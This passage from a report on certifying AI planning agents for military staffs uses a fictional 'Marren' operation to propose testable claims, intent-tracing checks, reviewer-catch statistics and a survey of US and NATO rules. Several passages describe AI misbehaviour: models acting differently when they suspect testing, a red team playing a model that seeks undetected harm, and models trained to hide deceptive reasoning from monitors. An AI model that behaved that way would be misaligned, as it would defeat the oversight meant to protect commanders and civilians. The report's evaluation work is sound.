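| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Two changes to the convoy schedule look alike, but one closes the road at school time |
| They know what information the system will receive | The agent chooses which reports to read |
| The connected tools and databases stay the same | Someone links the agent to police traffic data after certification |
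| Repeated trials are independent samples of stable behaviour | An early choice of route influences every later step |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | The agent remembers two weeks of late convoys and plans differently |
| The objective stays fixed | "Keep the road open" slowly comes to mean tonnes delivered |
| Parts that work separately also work together | The supply agent and the engineering agent expect the bridge on different days |
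| A person can understand the system and stop it in time | One officer receives 200 proposed changes an hour |

Changes to an agent's memory are easy to overlook because the version number stays the same. In one of the review's scenarios, an agent passes its picture of the sea from one watch to the next, mixing its own guesses with sensor reports. The relieving officer can't tell them apart, and no rule requires a new test.

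The review's conclusions are mostly inferences from how agents work and how the documents describe testing. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. They do cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models that each produced it less than 3% of the time alone. Although a planning staff isn't an attacker, the result is a good reason to test the whole system.

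### What a certifier can still claim

According to the review, the documented methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent plans campaigns safely". Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims that testers could support once better methods mature.

Three conditions help define the AI agent's job. The certifier trusts the agent for a stated role and setting, testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even if the final answer looks fine, and software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before the actions take effect.

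Another three deal with change over time. Testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs. They can find the cause of a real change and judge whether it was justified. Authorised corrections reach everything that relied on the old information, soon enough to matter.

The last four apply to teams of agents: testers have checked the team as well as its members, and they can observe the messages between agents, trace a failure to its source, and detect behaviour that appears only in the group.

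For Marren, a certificate might read: "Lists tasks and limits from written orders of up to 200 pages. Sends nothing to units. Valid until 1 March, or until anyone changes the model or adds a data source." Richard and colleagues want an expiry condition and a named person responsible for whatever testing can't settle. They also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified system and giving it some of the same live inputs as the working copy. If the frozen copy still reserves the road for families during the day and the working copy doesn't, the working copy has probably picked up something that changed its priorities.

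Richard and colleagues consider language models used as judges better suited to sorting cases for human attention than to certification. In studies that the review cites, such judges changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the grading instructions without changing the meaning. Altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. CNAS reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, indicated that it suspected this over 80% of the time in some evaluations of misalignment, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, the model misbehaved more. Test orders should therefore look like ordinary staff traffic, with the same formats, typing errors and irrelevant annexes.

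None of the ten claims covers whether people can supervise the agent. Richard and colleagues left this out because testing it would require experiments on people and a measured baseline for the agent's behaviour. So a tool could satisfy all ten claims even if its users approve everything it proposes.

### Four checks on one plan

The officer judging the Marren plan can use four checks to see whether it depends on the commander's purpose, without knowing how the tool performs in general. The easiest comes first, and the last requires someone who hasn't yet discussed the plan.

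The officer starts by tracing each main decision in the finished plan to a sentence in the intent, as the staff did for the lists from mission analysis with the source-tracing table. A main decision is one the commander would expect to hear about before anybody changed it, such as the convoy hours, the landing site or the size of the reserve. A campaign plan may contain thousands of details but perhaps a dozen main decisions. The officer then looks for a decision that serves each sentence of the intent. If nothing in the plan serves "families are staying", the commander should know before signing.

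Tracing can be too generous, because a determined officer can connect almost any decision to a broad purpose. "Day convoys keep the province supplied" sounds reasonable. So the next step is to change only the intent and have the tool plan again, as in the test suggested earlier for comparing planning tools. The commander writes down what ought to happen before anyone sees the new plans:

| Change to the intent | What should change | What should stay |
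|---|---|---|
| Civilians will get everything by sea, so the road matters only to the military | Convoys may run by day | The ban on striking the dam |
| The province must last until summer instead of spring | More delay is acceptable to capture the cranes intact | Families' hours on the road |
| Troops, not local police, will escort convoys to the end | More soldiers stay on escort duty | The plan for the port |

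The same plan may be best for two different purposes, so three unchanged plans are a much worse sign than one. The changes to the purpose have to be large enough that a competent planner would certainly do something different.

A plan can also change simply because somebody reworded the intent. To test for this, the officer rewords the original intent without changing its meaning. "Keep the people in their homes" might become "No family should have to leave because of this operation." Two people who had no part in the rewording should confirm that the meaning is the same, because officers often disagree about this. A plan made from the reworded intent should then keep the same main decisions.

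Some variation between runs is normal, so the officer needs a baseline from runs with the original wording. Suppose the tool leaves the road to families by day in 9 of 10 runs with the original wording and in 5 of 10 with the new one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time. If the counts were 36 of 40 and 20 of 40, that figure would fall below 0.1%. Each run must start from the same saved memory, or the tool may repeat its earlier plan.

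The two tests have to be run together, because a tool that ignores the intent passes the rewording test perfectly, while one that reacts to any change in wording may look responsive when the intent changes. Richard and colleagues recommend a similar approach for teams of agents. Testers slightly distort messages, including the commander's first instruction, and watch where the distortion grows.

Finally, someone outside the drafting team reads the tasks, timings and priorities with the purpose paragraph removed, then briefs the plan back to the commander and says what the operation seems to be for. "To get as much military cargo north as possible" would be a bad sign. The commander should also ask what the reader would do if the bridge collapsed. Human plans often fail this kind of test too, as Shattuck's battalions showed, so a wrong answer may mean only that the order is badly written,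 which is still worth fixing before it goes out.

### How many departures do reviewers catch?

These checks depend on people noticing what is wrong, and a headquarters can measure how often they do. Suppose an officer plants 20 departures from the commander's intent in otherwise sound plans. Some openly contradict the intent, such as a strike on the dam, and others are omissions, such as leaving out the morning mine sweep. Reviewers who don't know how many there are or where they are catch 14 of the 20.

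That is 70%, but 20 is a small sample. The 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 88%. If a real plan holds five departures and the reviewers catch each one independently, their chance of finding all five is

*0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17*

or about 17%. Using the ends of the interval, it could be as low as 2% or as high as 53%. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take more than 300 planted departures, which a headquarters could build up over several exercises.

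Whether a reviewer catches one mistake is unlikely to be independent of whether they catch another. A tired reviewer misses several in a row. A reviewer who shares the planners' belief that families will drive at night will overlook every departure that follows from it. Finding one mistake can also prompt the reviewer to go back and look for others.

Suppose reviewers catch 95% of contradictions and 45% of omissions, which averages 70% if the two are equally common. They then have a 77% chance of catching all five errors in a plan with five contradictions, and a 2% chance in a plan with five omissions. If half the plans are of each kind, reviewers catch all five about 40% of the time, compared with 17% if each error had an independent 70% chance of being caught. But they catch none about 2.5% of the time, ten times as often as independence would predict. The commander may care more about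 the chance of catching none, because a review that finds nothing suggests that the plan is sound.

A second reviewer helps most when they make different mistakes from the first. Two reviewers who each independently catch 70% of departures from the intent would together catch 91%, and in a plan with five departures they would find all five 62% of the time. If the second misses exactly what the first misses, they would find all five 17% of the time, the same as one reviewer alone. An engineer or a civil affairs officer may therefore be more useful than another planner.

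The test should include some plans with no planted departures, because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise score 20 out of 20. People plant the errors they can imagine, which are probably easier to find than the ones a model makes. Richard and colleagues point to a published list of 14 ways teams of language models fail, which could guide the choice of departures, and suggest replaying failures from earlier trials. Both ideas would make the planted departures more like real ones.

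### Which rules cover planning software

The best-known American rule on military autonomy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explains that people who authorise or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

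The directive's first edition did mention the commander's intent. The Federation of American Scientists quotes its 2012 definition of an "unintended engagement", which covers force that damages people or objects the operators didn't mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. That would cover a missile that hits the wrong house, but not a convoy timetable that prompts a thousand families to leave.

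The line between weapons and other software may move. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking the detection of a target to the strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. A tool that only drafts campaign plans would probably fall outside even that definition. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* said that people routinely confuse the existing categories. The deadline was 3 September, so a certifier needs to check which edition is in force.

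NSPM-11 also applies more widely, to AI across the military and intelligence agencies. According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells software to the government, it requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing throughout. No vendor may disable or modify a fielded system without federal approval, and commanders remain responsible at every level. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects these principles to become contract requirements. Steerability comes closest to protecting intent, but a steerable tool will also follow a badly stated purpose. Neither firm's summary describes a test of whether a plan serves what the commander meant.

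Congress has added requirements for testing. CNAS lists three sections of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026:

- Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models.
- Section 1535 sets up a senior committee on policy for advanced AI.
- Section 6603 makes the intelligence agencies set testing standards that apply before they buy AI, including commercial models for classified networks.

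Assessing the model covers only part of a planning tool. At Marren, however good the model was, the plan could lose the limit on damage to the port because the document search never opened the civil affairs annex.

The Pentagon's instruction on operational testing, DoDI 5000.98, encourages more advanced simulations and automated test tools for AI (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*). More realistic tests would help, but they could still score plans only on speed and feasibility and leave out the commander's intent. Separate guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). It covers how programmers build software, so a tool built under it could still misread an order.

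*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a Senate provision for the next defence bill that would keep human authority over lethal force. The provision would not cover a supply plan or a choice of landing site unless force is involved. The House committee's proposal for the same bill would go further by extending the weapons rules to operational planning tools.

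NATO's principles cover planning software because the allies adopted them in 2021 for military AI in general. The six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability requires that an application have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout its life, which resembles the narrow certificate for Marren. Governability includes being able to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. The principles don't set a pass mark or specify how to show that a plan still reflects a commander's purpose.

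### Testing against the cost of delay

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, would consider intent at the start of the process. The Pentagon rates technologies from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operations. Browne and Bailey argue that this scale misses how AI fails in unfamiliar conditions. They would add five criteria: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. They define alignment as how well a system's objectives, behaviour and outputs fit the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders set.

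A low score on alignment could stop a system from entering service. In an urgent case, leaders could field it anyway if they knew about the shortfall and had a plan to reduce the risk. Browne and Bailey suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing finds no violation of certain constraints. But even after 300 trials without a violation, the true violation rate could still be about 1%. The Marren day convoys violate no constraint, so a tool that kept proposing them could pass. The framework would also need a test of purpose, such as changing the intent to see whether the plan changes with it.

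CNAS wants the government to treat misalignment separately from ordinary unreliability, because an unreliable system may correct its mistakes, while a misaligned one keeps working toward the wrong aim. It recommends experts in alignment, more public research, independent evaluators and ways to verify how developers trained their models. It also suggests that agencies using AI in sensitive work consider buying from at least two developers, so that one model can check another. This would help less where the models share the same errors.

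CNAS recommends a red-team exercise that would suit a planning headquarters particularly well. The red team assumes that the model is working against its operators, takes the access the model would have, and tries to do harm without being noticed. At Marren, an officer could play the planning agent for a day and try to get approval for a plan that empties the province.

Models often write out their reasoning, and monitors sometimes find an intention to deceive in it. CNAS also warns that if buyers reject every model with such reasoning, developers may train models to hide it while the deception continues.

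All this takes time, and the military has serious reasons to want speed. A staff without a useful tool may plan too slowly to save the cranes, and an enemy won't wait for the tool to be certified. Schmidt and Guertin, both former heads of the Pentagon's independent test office, accept that the force must adapt quickly. They praise a drone project that awarded contracts in as little as 110 days, compared with the usual 12 to 18 months. The White House has gone further with its memorandum NSPM-11, which Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes as a shift from governance first to adoption first, in line with the Pentagon's January strategy. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that the memorandum also aims to protect these systems from foreign theft and manipulation.

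Schmidt and Guertin nevertheless argue that the Pentagon can now field software faster than it can assess it, and that cutting the independent test office has made this worse. They are obviously attached to that office, but their F-35 example is fair. The simulator needed to test the fighter in difficult combat scenarios became usable only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 aircraft. Testers could still correct the faults they found, but at higher cost and with more risk in the meantime. Waiting for the simulator, though, would have kept those aircraft out of service for years.

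A rough calculation shows when it is worth waiting to test a planning tool. Suppose an untested tool helps in 95% of operations, for a gain of 1 each time, and does harm in 5%, for a loss of 10. Its average value is 0.45 per operation. A month of testing would cut the harmful cases to 2% and raise the average to 0.78. If the headquarters plans four operations a month, it gives up 1.8 in value by waiting and makes that up after six operations with the better tool. But if a new model arrives every month and needs the whole test again, the headquarters never makes up the lost value.

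Long tests therefore fit badly with frequent model changes. This is a strong argument against holding back every new version for months, but it has little force against most of what CNAS recommends, because hiring experts, funding research and buying from a second supplier needn't delay any particular plan. The four checks on a single plan are also short. Tracing a dozen decisions might take an hour, and the repeated runs can be done overnight.

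A headquarters can also start using a tool for one job while testing it for another. At Marren, the tool could list the deadlines in tonight's order, with an officer checking each one against the text, months before anyone lets it re-task the engineers.
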